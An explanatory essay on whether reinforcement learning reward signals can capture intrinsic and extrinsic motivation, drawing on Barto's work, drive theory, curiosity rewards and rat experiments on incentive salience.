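# Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning: how much of motivation a reward signal can capture

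## What reinforcement learning and psychology each mean by reward and motivation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward signal, and it learns to act in ways that maximize the total over time. The method has its roots in experiments on animal learning, and engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, control robots and reason in words. Psychologists who study motivation ask why an animal or a person starts doing something, how hard they work at it and what they aim for. They distinguish extrinsic motivation, which is acting for a separate outcome such as pay or a grade, from intrinsic motivation, which is acting because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable.

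Researchers in both fields use the words "reward" and "reinforcement", but with slightly different meanings. Since the early 1990s, some computer scientists have given their agents an analogue of curiosity, usually by adding a bonus to the reward signal when the agent does something like reach an unfamiliar place. Whether this is intrinsic motivation, and how much of motivation a single number can capture, depends a good deal on what the terms mean.

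### The reinforcement learning loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the basic reinforcement learning setup in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. An agent interacts with its environment in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, which can be anything from the voltage on a motor to the decision to have lunch. One step later it receives a reward signal, always a single number, and enters a new state.

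One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its learning agent detects only whether the battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can brings a reward signal of +1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the signal is −3. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which formally gives a probability for each action in each state. For instance, a policy might be to always search when the battery is high and to recharge nine times out of ten when it is low.

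What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the reward signals still to come. That sum can grow without limit if the robot never stops working, so researchers usually count later signals for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onward, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward signal, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the battery is low and only the next three steps matter. If the robot keeps searching, it finds a can on each of the first two steps and then runs flat, for reward signals of 1, 1 and −3. If it recharges first, it gets nothing on the first step and finds a can on each of the next two, for signals of 0, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, searching has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 2.43 = −0.53 and recharging has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the robot should recharge. If the reward signals stay the same but γ is 0.4,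 the returns are 0.92 for searching and 0.56 for recharging, so the robot should search and let the battery die.

An agent rarely knows what will follow from an action, so most methods have it learn a value function, which predicts the return from each state, or from each action in each state, under a given policy. A simple way to learn one is to average the returns that have followed each state. A state's value can be higher or lower than the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto show this with an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square gives a reward of 10 but moves the agent near the edge, and that square's value is only 8.8. Leaving another gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to a better position, and that square's value is 5.3.

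Reinforcement learning's use of reward rests on an assumption that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. They support it on practical grounds, listing tasks such as walking, escaping from mazes and playing chess, for which researchers have found or could find a suitable number, and observing that the approach has proved flexible.

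### Rewards and reward signals

In ordinary speech a reward is a thing, such as a biscuit or a bonus, and neuroscientists use the word in much the same way. Schultz (2015), in *Reward*, characterises rewards by their effect on behaviour, which is to "make us come back for more." But no sense organ detects reward as such. An apple stimulates receptors that respond to its colour and form, and the brain then constructs a signal of the apple's value to the animal.

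Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this distinction to machines. Barto prefers to call the number an agent receives a reward signal, because it is much more like the output of a brain's reward system than like an apple. Most machine learning researchers call the number "reward", which can cause confusion about where it comes from.

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. They also put the computation of reward there, even though it presumably happens inside the body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning obscures this. It shows the agent and the environment as two boxes, and the environment contains a critic, which turns states into reward signals that score the agent's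 behaviour but don't tell it what it should have done. A reader who takes the agent for a whole animal will picture someone outside it handing out food, and will conclude that the theory covers only extrinsic motivation. Barto has redrawn the diagram to make explicit that the boundary between agent and environment is not the skin.

The mathematics doesn't specify how a critic should work. Barto points out that a problem is well posed with any bounded function from states to numbers as its reward. He regards this as a strength, because the same algorithms can then be used on very different problems. But the theory therefore takes as given what makes an event rewarding, which psychologists of motivation have argued about for a century.

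### Drive reduction and the findings against it

Barto defines motivation as the processes that influence the arousal, strength and direction of behaviour, that is, whether an animal acts, how vigorously, and toward what. In the mid-twentieth century, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed an influential theory of all three. According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), the theory is based on four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. A need creates a drive, which energises behaviour, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food will press again because the food reduced its hunger.

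Hull used secondary reinforcement to explain everything else that animals work for. If a tone regularly comes before food, the tone becomes reinforcing too. This effect fades unless the tone is occasionally paired with food again.

Both parts of this theory translate easily into reinforcement learning. Drive reduction can serve as a reward function, so that if a deficit falls from 5 to 3, the reward signal is 2. Barto notes that designers of artificial agents commonly define rewards this way, using variables such as fuel level or temperature. Secondary reinforcement corresponds to the value function. When an action takes the agent to a state from which it predicts a higher return, the rise in the prediction reinforces the action before any primary reward signal arrives.

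Experimenters kept finding behaviour that did not fit the theory. Nissen had reported in 1930 that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, even though the crossing should have raised their arousal and nobody had paired the new area with food. Under some conditions, hungry rats chose to explore unfamiliar spaces rather than eat. Montgomery found that well-fed rats preferred exploring a maze to going back to their nest. Butler showed that rhesus monkeys would learn to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a chance to look around.

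The best-known case is Harry Harlow's work with rhesus monkeys, published in 1950. The monkeys spent hours on complicated mechanical puzzles and learned to unlatch them without error, though they received no food, water or other external reward for doing so. Ryan and colleagues identify the title of one of Harlow's reports on this work as the first scientific use of the term "intrinsic motivation."

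One reply from defenders of drive theory was that novelty may make an animal anxious and exploring relieves the anxiety. But an anxious animal ought to keep away, and Montgomery found that frightened animals generally explored less. A better reply was that exploration had become a secondary reinforcer because it had led to food in the past, which would have left Hull's list of needs intact. The evidence goes against this too. Children and young animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. The opportunity to explore also keeps its power to reinforce other behaviour without being paired with food again, whereas a secondary reinforcer loses its power. In reinforcement learning terms, the attraction of exploring behaves like part of the primary reward signal and not like a learned prediction in the value function.

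The remaining option was to add to the list, and researchers proposed drives to explore, to manipulate, to look at things and to avoid boredom. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not really drives. They correspond to no deficit in the body, and no act of consumption ends them as a meal ends hunger. An exploring animal also seeks out novelty, so an increase in the supposed drive seems to reinforce its behaviour, whereas Hull's theory requires a decrease.

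White proposed to group these urges as competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and to attribute them to a general "intrinsic need to deal with the environment." On this view, an animal plays and explores in "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis," and so learns skills it can later use for many purposes. White thought drive theories were incomplete rather than wrong. Both sides could accept that curiosity is useful for survival. They disagreed about whether curiosity motivates an animal only because of what it has led to earlier in that animal's life.

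These experiments refute Hull's account of *what* reinforces. They are much weaker evidence against reinforcement itself, since Butler's monkeys learned in the ordinary way for an unusual reward. A reinforcement learning theorist can therefore accommodate the results by changing the critic.

Specifying what the new critic should respond to is harder. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne suggested novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, with moderate amounts more attractive than extremes. In a 1957 experiment that Barto describes, Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats one at a time in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. Horizontal stripes look almost constant to a running rat, while vertical ones keep changing. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but rats that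 began with the vertical loop rarely switched. When the experimenters paired horizontal stripes with plain walls, the rats shifted toward the stripes, so complexity attracted them, not orientation. The walls never changed during a test, so a reward function that depends only on the scenery cannot produce such a shift. The signal must also depend in part on what the animal has already experienced.

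### Intrinsic does not mean internal

Computer scientists mostly quote the definitions in Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000). Intrinsic motivation is doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence," and extrinsic motivation is doing it to attain such a consequence. The two differ in the reason for acting, not the amount of effort. Two students may work equally hard at the same homework, one out of curiosity and the other for a parent's approval.

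Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation by telling a participant that the work is over, then leaving them alone with the task and some distractions. They treat more time spent on the task, with no outside reason to do it, as a sign of stronger intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci explain intrinsic motivation by innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging).

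Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, which is different from motivation that merely comes from inside. Roboticists have often equated the two, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call a confusion in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, using homework to illustrate the difference. A child who works to avoid punishment by the parents has an external and extrinsic motivation. A child who works in the belief that it will lead to a dream job has an internal motivation, because nobody else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who works because they enjoy the mathematics is intrinsically motivated. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, likewise class hunger as internal but extrinsic, since the stimulus arises in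 the body and the animal acts to get food.

"Internal" describes where a reward signal originates, while "intrinsic" describes why the agent acts. The distinction matters more if, as Schultz argues, the brain constructs every reward signal, including the one that follows a parent's praise. In that case, we cannot tell curiosity from a wish for approval by looking at where the signal is finally computed.

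A machine's reasons for acting are hard to define, and Oudeyer and Kaplan suspect that defining intrinsic motivation by means and ends may be circular even for people. They instead draw on Berlyne and call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, such as what an agent perceives and what it expected, regardless of what the information is about. This definition includes a search for surprising situations of any kind but excludes a search for food or water to keep the body in balance.

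An engineer can program this definition, which is a large advantage. But a formula that compares predictions with observations leaves out enjoyment and needs such as autonomy, which are central to Ryan and Deci's concept. Work on the psychological theory may narrow this gap. In *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2025) argue for modelling Ryan and Deci's theory computationally, beginning with competence and optimal challenge.

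### Adding intrinsic reward to task reward

Working engineers tend to draw the line more simply. For Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extrinsic rewards come from outside sources and relate directly to the task, while intrinsic rewards are often independent of any particular task and encourage generally useful behaviour such as exploration. The common recipe is to add the two:

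total reward signal = task reward + weight × intrinsic reward

Aubret and colleagues give each term in the combined reward a separate weight, while Yu and colleagues use weights that sum to one. The two forms are equivalent as long as the task reward has a positive weight, because multiplying every reward signal by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

The weight on the intrinsic reward can change which action the robot chooses. Suppose it can either pick up a can, worth 1, or enter an unfamiliar corridor that earns an intrinsic reward of 3. Ignoring later steps, a weight of 0.2 makes the corridor worth 0.6, so the robot picks up the can, while a weight of 0.5 makes it worth 1.5, so the robot explores. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game, and an intrinsic reward can similarly draw an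 agent away from its task.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced curiosity rewards of this kind in 1991, emphasised that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning also serves for curiosity and boredom, so the agent needs no separate system. If this account is complete, hunger and curiosity differ only in the formula that produces the reward, and motivation is just a choice of reward function. Barto defends the approach but grants that reward signals are only one component of motivation. A designer who adds a new reward term for every new behaviour is also doing much what White criticised drive theorists for in 1959. But the designer has to write the term down and run the agent, which may then not behave as intended.

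## Barto's argument that reward signals are one part of motivation

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter drafted in 2012 and published in 2013, Barto concluded that a machine can be motivated to learn and can have an analogue of intrinsic motivation, but that reward signals are only one component of motivation. The chapter gave a fuller reply to an objection that he and Şimşek had discussed in 2005, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*. A learning problem isn't coherently defined until someone supplies a reward function, which suggests that a reinforcement learning system is "clearly extrinsically motivated." Barto and Şimşek thought this conclusion was mistaken. A sceptic can raise the same objection to an agent with a curiosity bonus, and say that its motivation is as extrinsic as any other agent's because it is rewarded according to a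 function that somebody else defined.

### Why the learning rule works with any source of reward

Barto starts from the claim that the processes of learning and choosing actions "don't care" whether a reward signal is intrinsic or extrinsic. We can see this in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Barto, Singh and Lewis use in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s. After each action it revises the estimate:

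new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward signal, γ is the discount rate, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The last term is the highest estimate for any action b in the next state, s′. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward signal is 1, the best estimate in the next state is also 2, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 1.8 + 0.1 × (1 + 1.8) = 2.08. The result is the same whether the robot received the reward for picking up a soda can or for entering an unfamiliar corridor.

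But an agent learns better from some reward signals than from others. Curiosity rewards are hard to learn from because they change as the agent learns. Suppose the robot values the corridor at 1, ignoring rewards from later steps, and the corridor then stops being novel and earns no reward. Each further visit lowers the estimate by only a tenth, so it is still about 0.35 after ten visits. Barto and Şimşek had this problem in their own experiments, where the agent placed a high value on some actions long after the intrinsic reward for them had disappeared. The intrinsic reward also did little to help the agent with its task.

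### Where reward signals arise

Barto also uses "agent" more narrowly than the sceptic does, to mean only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, rather than the whole animal or robot. Besides movements, the agent's actions can include releasing a hormone or adjusting a parameter of some other process.

Barto then divides the environment into an external environment, which is the world outside the organism, and an internal environment, which is everything inside the organism except the learning component. He puts the critic in the internal environment, so every reward signal arises inside the organism, whatever triggers it. For example, drinking water produces a reward signal in combination with thirst, and recalling a memory might produce one without any outside event.

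In the mathematics, the state of the problem becomes a pair, (internal state, external state), and the reward function can depend on both. Barto bases this loosely on an account of motivation from the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates:

central motive state = internal state × incentive factor

The incentive factor represents features of the object, such as how good a food tastes. If we score both factors from 0 to 1, water with an incentive of 0.5 produces a motive of 0.4 in an animal whose thirst is 0.8, and no motive in an animal whose thirst is 0. The water is the same in both cases, so a reward function that depended only on the outside world would give both animals the same reward.

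Thirst is one of what Barto calls the "vegetative" aspects of the internal environment. The internal environment also has "informational" aspects, such as memories, beliefs and expectations, which allow the theory to include curiosity. An event is surprising only relative to an expectation and novel only relative to a memory, so a critic with access to the agent's expectations and memories can compute a reward signal for surprise or novelty. Barto also allows the agent's own policy, value function and world model to influence the reward signal. In Schmidhuber's version of curiosity, as Barto and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a reward signal for improving its predictions but not for merely making correct ones, since it could predict correctly by staring at a blank wall.

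This step makes the boundary between agent and environment somewhat less clear. Sutton and Barto's textbook places the computation of reward outside the agent so that the agent cannot rewrite it, but an agent rewarded for better predictions affects its later reward signals whenever it learns. Barto's chapter requires only that the agent not have complete control over the sources of its reward signals. A curious agent can meet this condition as long as it has to reduce its prediction errors by learning about the world and cannot simply set them to whatever values give the most reward.

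### What "intrinsic" means if every reward signal is internal

Barto and Şimşek point out that dividing the environment adds detail to the usual diagram without changing it, so reinforcement learning theory has always allowed for intrinsic reward. They go further and write that, on this model, "all reward is intrinsic."

In that sentence "intrinsic" can only mean internal, which is not what Ryan and Deci mean by it. The argument removes one reason for thinking that reinforcement learning must be extrinsic, namely that the agent receives reward through a separate input channel. It doesn't determine which reward signals to call intrinsic.

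Barto and Şimşek propose distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic reward by the range of problems the reward function is meant for. Extrinsic reward comes from a problem-specific function, such as one that teaches a system to play backgammon or dispatch elevators. Intrinsic reward comes from a function designed to help with a wide class of problems, for instance by encouraging efficient exploration or the testing of hypotheses. An engineer can apply this test easily, knowing which problem the system is for, but it is harder to apply to an animal. Eating is useful in practically every environment an animal might live in, so a reward signal for eating looks problem-independent, yet hunger is a standard example of an extrinsic motive.

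By 2012 Barto had proposed a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, based on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success, and had stopped looking for a clean division. He still considered the psychologists' definition adequate for most purposes, because it reminds designers that a reward function can depend on more than success at a task.

### Lieberman's view that a reward signal is extrinsic

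Lieberman (2020), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, distinguishes between receiving goals from an outside entity and having goals of one's own. A system with its own goals can consider whether, and how, an outside goal fits with them. Reinforcement learning systems cannot do this, in Lieberman's view, because the reward signal is their "sole extrinsic motivating factor." He thinks they also cannot explain themselves, because they have no goals of their own in which to express an explanation. He says human organisations similarly become rigid or dictatorial if they rely only on incentives.

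Barto answered this objection before it was raised. The reward signal comes from outside the learning component but from inside the organism, where the critic may compute it from the organism's own memories and predictions. This is a good answer if "extrinsic" means coming from the outside world.

However, Lieberman is at least as concerned with whose goals they are. An engineer wrote the critic, so a robot's curiosity is arguably the engineer's goal and not the robot's. The evolutionary part of Barto's chapter suggests the reply that people did not write their own critics either. They enjoy play and exploration because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and we still regard the enjoyment as theirs. If an outside origin were enough to make a motive extrinsic, no human motive would be intrinsic.

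I don't think this reply addresses the whole complaint, because a simple Q-learning agent with a curiosity bonus has only a table of estimated returns.

Nothing in the table represents a goal that the agent could compare with its user's, even with the bonus added. Lieberman's point about explanation has held up less well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write out chains of reasoning, as Matt Riemer, an engineer at IBM, told Brodsky for *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*. Such reasoning doesn't necessarily describe the model's own goals, though.

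### Klopf's heterostasis and the case for maximising

Barto's view of motivation owes much to A. Harry Klopf, a scientist at a US Air Force laboratory. In 1977 Barto joined an Air Force-funded project at the University of Massachusetts to evaluate Klopf's theory of the brain. According to Barto's (2019) account in *Reinforcement Learning*, Klopf hypothesised that individual neurons are hedonists, each working to maximise a local analogue of pleasure and minimise a local analogue of pain.

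Klopf argued that an organism's primary goal is heterostasis, his term for the condition in which an internal variable is at its maximum. He considered homeostasis, which means keeping variables such as body temperature within narrow limits, a subgoal, and rejected the common view that it is the primary goal.

Barto says that equilibrium-seeking is a restricted case of maximisation. A system that seeks equilibrium minimises the gap between its current state and a target, and he accepts that minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative. To show the difference, he compares looking for a particular website with looking for the best-tasting wine. You recognise the website when you find it, and the search ends. To find the best wine, you would, in principle, have to try every variety.

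Barto draws the same contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. The supervised system measures its error and adjusts itself to reduce that error to zero, so it moves toward an equilibrium. A reward signal is an evaluation, which can be produced without knowing the right answer. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 article for Communications of the ACM, he compares it to a film's score on a review website. The score shows how well critics liked the film but not what would have made it better, so the filmmaker has to experiment.

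Barto thinks this need for constant exploration makes reinforcement learning suitable for systems whose abilities keep growing. He also defends the approach against the objection that nature rarely produces optimal results. He cares about the search for improvements, which a system can carry out without ever reaching the best solution.

However, maximising reward doesn't guarantee open-ended learning. Barto notes that a reward function can encode drive reduction, and an agent that loses points for every degree away from a target temperature does best by reaching the target and staying there. Once the soda-can robot has found its best policy, its reward gives it no incentive to learn anything else. To keep learning, an agent needs a reward signal that changes as its abilities grow. Barto and Şimşek therefore require intrinsic reward to diminish with repetition, so that the agent moves on to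 another skill. Klopf's principle allows for continued learning, but the designer of the critic has to provide for it.

Barto has repeated his criticism of homeostasis since March 2025, when he and Sutton were named winners of the Turing Award (Axios, *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025). In an interview with Communications of the ACM, *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, he said that keeping things the same is "just not what intelligence is about." He added that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had observed that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing. In his own article, Barto is more reserved about Klopf, writing that not all of Klopf's theory survived examination.

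### What it takes to be motivated to learn

Many machines learn without being motivated to. Barto distinguishes between learning from surprise and being motivated by surprise to act. An ordinary image classifier adjusts itself when it mislabels a picture, but it doesn't seek out pictures it will mislabel. The psychologist Edward Tolman believed that rats also learn without motivation, constantly mapping their surroundings whether or not anything reinforces them.

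Barto and Şimşek require motivation to show in behaviour, so the agent must "want" to bring an event about. They illustrate this with pseudo-rewards, which engineers use to train individual skills. A pseudo-reward for turning on a light might make a robot better at the skill without making it more likely to go to the switch. An intrinsic reward, however, enters the value function that guides the robot's behaviour, so the robot returns to the switch and practises.

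Barto's chapter also cites a stricter condition from David McFarland and Thomas Bösser's 1993 book *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*. They argue that we can usefully describe behaviour in terms of motivation only if the agent has some autonomy. By autonomy they mean self-control, where the agent's behaviour changes because of explicit decision processes that weigh alternatives. Internal states are not enough, because a clockwork automaton may have many of them but never compares one course of action with another.

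Barto doesn't check particular algorithms against this condition, and some would meet it more clearly than others. A Q-learning agent has an estimate for each action and usually picks the action with the highest. If the soda-can robot estimates a return of 1.7 for recharging and −0.5 for searching, it recharges because of that comparison, which is at least a simple form of weighing alternatives. An agent that uses a world model to predict the results of several plans more plausibly meets the condition. But some agents learn a policy directly, as a set of action probabilities for each state. Such an agent might recharge nine times out of ten without comparing any options when it chooses. Any comparison took place earlier, when training raised the probability of actions that had turned out well.

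Two agents could therefore learn from the same reward signal and behave almost identically, even though only one meets McFarland and Bösser's condition. Anyone who accepts the condition has to look at how an agent makes decisions as well as at its reward function. The condition is arguably too strict, though, since we still say that people are motivated when they act from habit.

The condition also concerns motivation in general. For an agent to be motivated *to learn*, its choices must depend on what it expects to learn. A chess program that learns only because better play wins more games doesn't meet this requirement, but an agent that picks one activity over another because it expects to improve more at it arguably does. Such an agent may still lack intrinsic motivation in Ryan and Deci's sense, which involves interest and enjoyment. Barto observes that standard reinforcement learning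 theory doesn't mention feelings and regards them as inessential to a framework based on optimisation, though he allows that this may exclude something important.

### What reward signals leave out

Barto writes that contemporary psychology and neuroscience indicate that reward signals are "only one component of the complex processes involved in motivation," a concession he makes near the start of the chapter and again in its summary. He cites Daw and Shohamy (2008), whose review *The cognitive neuroscience of motivation and learning* connects motivation with memory. They compare a distinction within motivation to the one between declarative memory, which holds facts and events that a person can consciously recall, and nondeclarative memory, which includes skills and habits. They also present data linking memory processes to reinforcement learning.

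Barto accepts that a reward function corresponds naturally to the forces that direct an agent's activity, but denies that it accounts for all of the agent's motivation. For example, it leaves out built-in behaviour. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in natural conditions, have described innate mechanisms that trigger fixed patterns of action, which an animal doesn't have to learn from reward. Similarly, many successful reinforcement learning systems start with behaviours that engineers have carefully designed. Barto and colleagues also exclude instinctive behaviour from what a suitable reward function can cover.

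An organism may also contain several optimising components with different objectives, and Barto says these need arbitration mechanisms to coordinate them. For example, one component of the soda-can robot might learn to collect cans while another learns to avoid damage. When a can lies at the top of a staircase, something has to decide which component controls the wheels. A designer could add the two reward signals together, which requires choosing how many cans a fall is worth, or keep them separate and write a rule for settling conflicts. Either way, the robot's behaviour depends on a decision that isn't part of either reward signal.

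Barto also mentions theories of intrinsic motivation that do not use reinforcement learning, including Karl Friston's free-energy account. He sets aside emotion, which he considers closely linked with motivation, and social influences such as imitation and help from adults. These are large gaps for a theory of human motivation, but they weaken his main argument less, because it requires only that some reward signals can serve as intrinsic motives.

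In his interview with Brodsky after the Turing Award, Barto put more emphasis on multiple objectives. He called multi-criterion reinforcement learning, in which a system has several reward functions, "really quite important," and said that different parts of the brain probably receive different signals. He also returned to Klopf's idea, suggesting that the brain may be a society of interacting agents whose goals may differ. He acknowledged that this hypothesis is unusual, and he did not say how the agents would resolve conflicts between their goals.

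Barto is also sceptical that one principle can explain all of intrinsic motivation. His chapter argues that the best reward function depends on the range of tasks we want an agent to do well. He disagrees, for example, with Schmidhuber's view that intrinsic motivation exists mainly to improve an agent's predictions, and thinks prediction matters because it helps with control. We can't control the weather, but we can use a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

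Some researchers still favour a single principle. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) proposes a hierarchy with one unchanging objective at the top, temporary drives such as thirst below it, and specific goals, such as walking to a particular well, at the bottom. All the drives serve the objective. Thirst, for instance, keeps an animal alive so that it can go on exploring. When drives compete, the agent can favour whichever one best serves the objective. But the paper's examples of an objective include exploration, survival and empowerment, which is roughly the agent's influence over what happens to it. These can lead to very different behaviour, since a cautious animal might avoid an unfamiliar cave that an inquisitive one would enter. Someone therefore still has to choose the objective, and on Barto's view the right choice depends on the environments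 the agent will face.

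## Rats whose wants change before they taste any new reward

A reinforcement learning agent can learn from its reward signals that food is worth less on a full stomach. When a meal produces a smaller signal than before, the agent lowers the value of whatever led to that meal. Rats sometimes change their behaviour before they could have learned this way. In other experiments, they change only after trying the food or drink in their new condition. A theory that derives motivation from reward signals has to explain both results.

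### Three experiments on changing needs

In 1971 Mollenauer trained rats to run along an alley for food. According to Barto, rats that were always hungry consistently ran faster than rats that were always well fed. A third group learned the task while hungry and then ran it while well fed. These rats slowed down immediately, without first having to find the food less rewarding.

After such a switch, a rat's running speed can depend on its past hunger as well as its present hunger. In *Simultaneous shifts in reward magnitude and level of food deprivation* (1971), all the rats ended up running for ten pellets while only mildly hungry. How hungry they had been in training still affected their speed for as long as they received the pellets. In *Effect of shifts in body weight on rats' straight alley performance* (1973), Capaldi trained rats for 55 trials at 75% of their body weight and then shifted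 them to 90%. With a small reward, they slowed to the speed of a comparison group trained only at 90%. With a large reward, they became even slower than the comparison group.

Hunger is also a limited test because a rat that slows down on a full stomach may be drawing on past experience of eating when full. Dayan and Berridge (2014) note in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that animals often go on eating when they are already fairly full. Laboratory rats, however, never experience salt deficiency unless someone induces it.

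In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used salt deficiency in an experiment with 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then delivered a pulse of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before a pulse of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

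After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although salt this strong had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour toward the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Pressing the salt lever had never produced salt, so the rats were not repeating an action they had learned would get it.

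Later that day the rats tasted the solution and responded as if they liked it. But when they were tested again after several days with free access to salt, they had partly gone back to avoiding the salt lever, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they liked it. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats see a lever as attractive, but the change was specific to the salt lever.

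The third set of experiments gave a different result. Bernard Balleine, Anthony Dickinson and their colleagues studied what they call incentive learning, in which an animal learns how good an outcome is in a particular bodily condition. Dayan describes one of their experiments, from 1995, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001). Hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence to earn a food pellet. The experimenters then tested half of the rats hungry and half well fed, without giving them any pellets. The well-fed rats performed the second action, nearest the food, much less often than the hungry rats. But they performed the first action just as often, although it was useful only as a step toward food they no longer wanted.

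In another version, some rats ate a few of the pellets while well fed before the test, with no chance to perform either action. These rats, too, then performed the first action less. Dickinson and Balleine found a similar effect with thirst. Rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When they later became thirsty, they favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

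### Why stored values give the wrong answer

Suppose an agent stores one value for the salt lever and has no information about its body. Each pulse of salt produces a reward signal of −1 when the body has enough salt and +1 when the body is deficient. After each pairing, the agent moves that value a tenth of the way toward the reward signal.

The value starts at 0 and falls to −0.995 after 50 pairings. The drugs change the agent's body but not this number, so the agent should still avoid the lever the next day. If salt followed the lever, the value would become positive after seven more pairings. But the rats received no salt during the crucial test. With a reward signal of 0 each time, the value can only rise from −0.995 toward 0, so the agent could at most become indifferent to the lever.

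In the alley, Mollenauer's rats slowed down at once when they were well fed. If the same agent runs faster when it expects more reward, it should instead start its first well-fed run at full speed and slow down over later runs, as the food turns out to be worth less.

Stored values could still explain why a well-fed rat slows down, since being well fed is an unfamiliar situation and what the rat learned while hungry may carry over only partly. But partial carryover doesn't explain why rats are drawn to the salt lever, because it would only weaken their learned avoidance of it.

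A stored-value account explains incentive learning better. It correctly predicts that a well-fed rat will keep performing the first of two actions until it has new experience, but it doesn't explain why eating the pellets separately affects that action. The rats did not receive a disappointing pellet after performing the action, so its stored value should not have fallen. For the separate eating to have an effect, the rats must also have known that the action led to that kind of pellet.

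### A gain on reward

The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues explain the salt result with incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue attractive and hard to ignore. They call its effect "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of receiving the reward. On their view, the brain recomputes incentive salience each time the animal meets the cue, using what the animal has learned and its present condition. Bindra and Toates's central motive state combines the same two factors.

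Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turn the idea into a formula. They add a positive number, κ (kappa), which represents the relevant appetite, in one of two ways:

- multiplicative: "wanting" = κ × r + γ × V(next state)
- additive: "wanting" = r + log κ + γ × V(next state)

Here r is the learned reward associated with the cue, γ is the discount rate, and V is the stored value of what comes next. When κ is 1, both formulas give the ordinary stored value. A κ above 1 represents a stronger appetite, and a κ below 1 represents satiety.

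For the salt lever, r is about −1, and we can ignore what comes after the salt. If κ rises to 5, the multiplicative formula gives −5, so a salt-deficient rat would avoid the lever even more. The additive formula, with a natural logarithm, gives −1 + 1.61 = 0.61, so the rat approaches. A negative κ in the multiplicative formula would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the ranking of different salt solutions, making the most disgusting one the most attractive. The additive formula preserves the ranking because it adds the same amount to each solution's value.

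The multiplicative formula can explain Mollenauer's result, since a lower κ for food immediately makes the end of the alley less attractive. The additive formula explains the salt lever, including the partial return to avoidance once the rats had enough salt. Zhang and colleagues also cite recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in reward, where neurons fired strongly to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted salt. After the rats became salt-deficient, but before they had tasted salt in that condition, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone.

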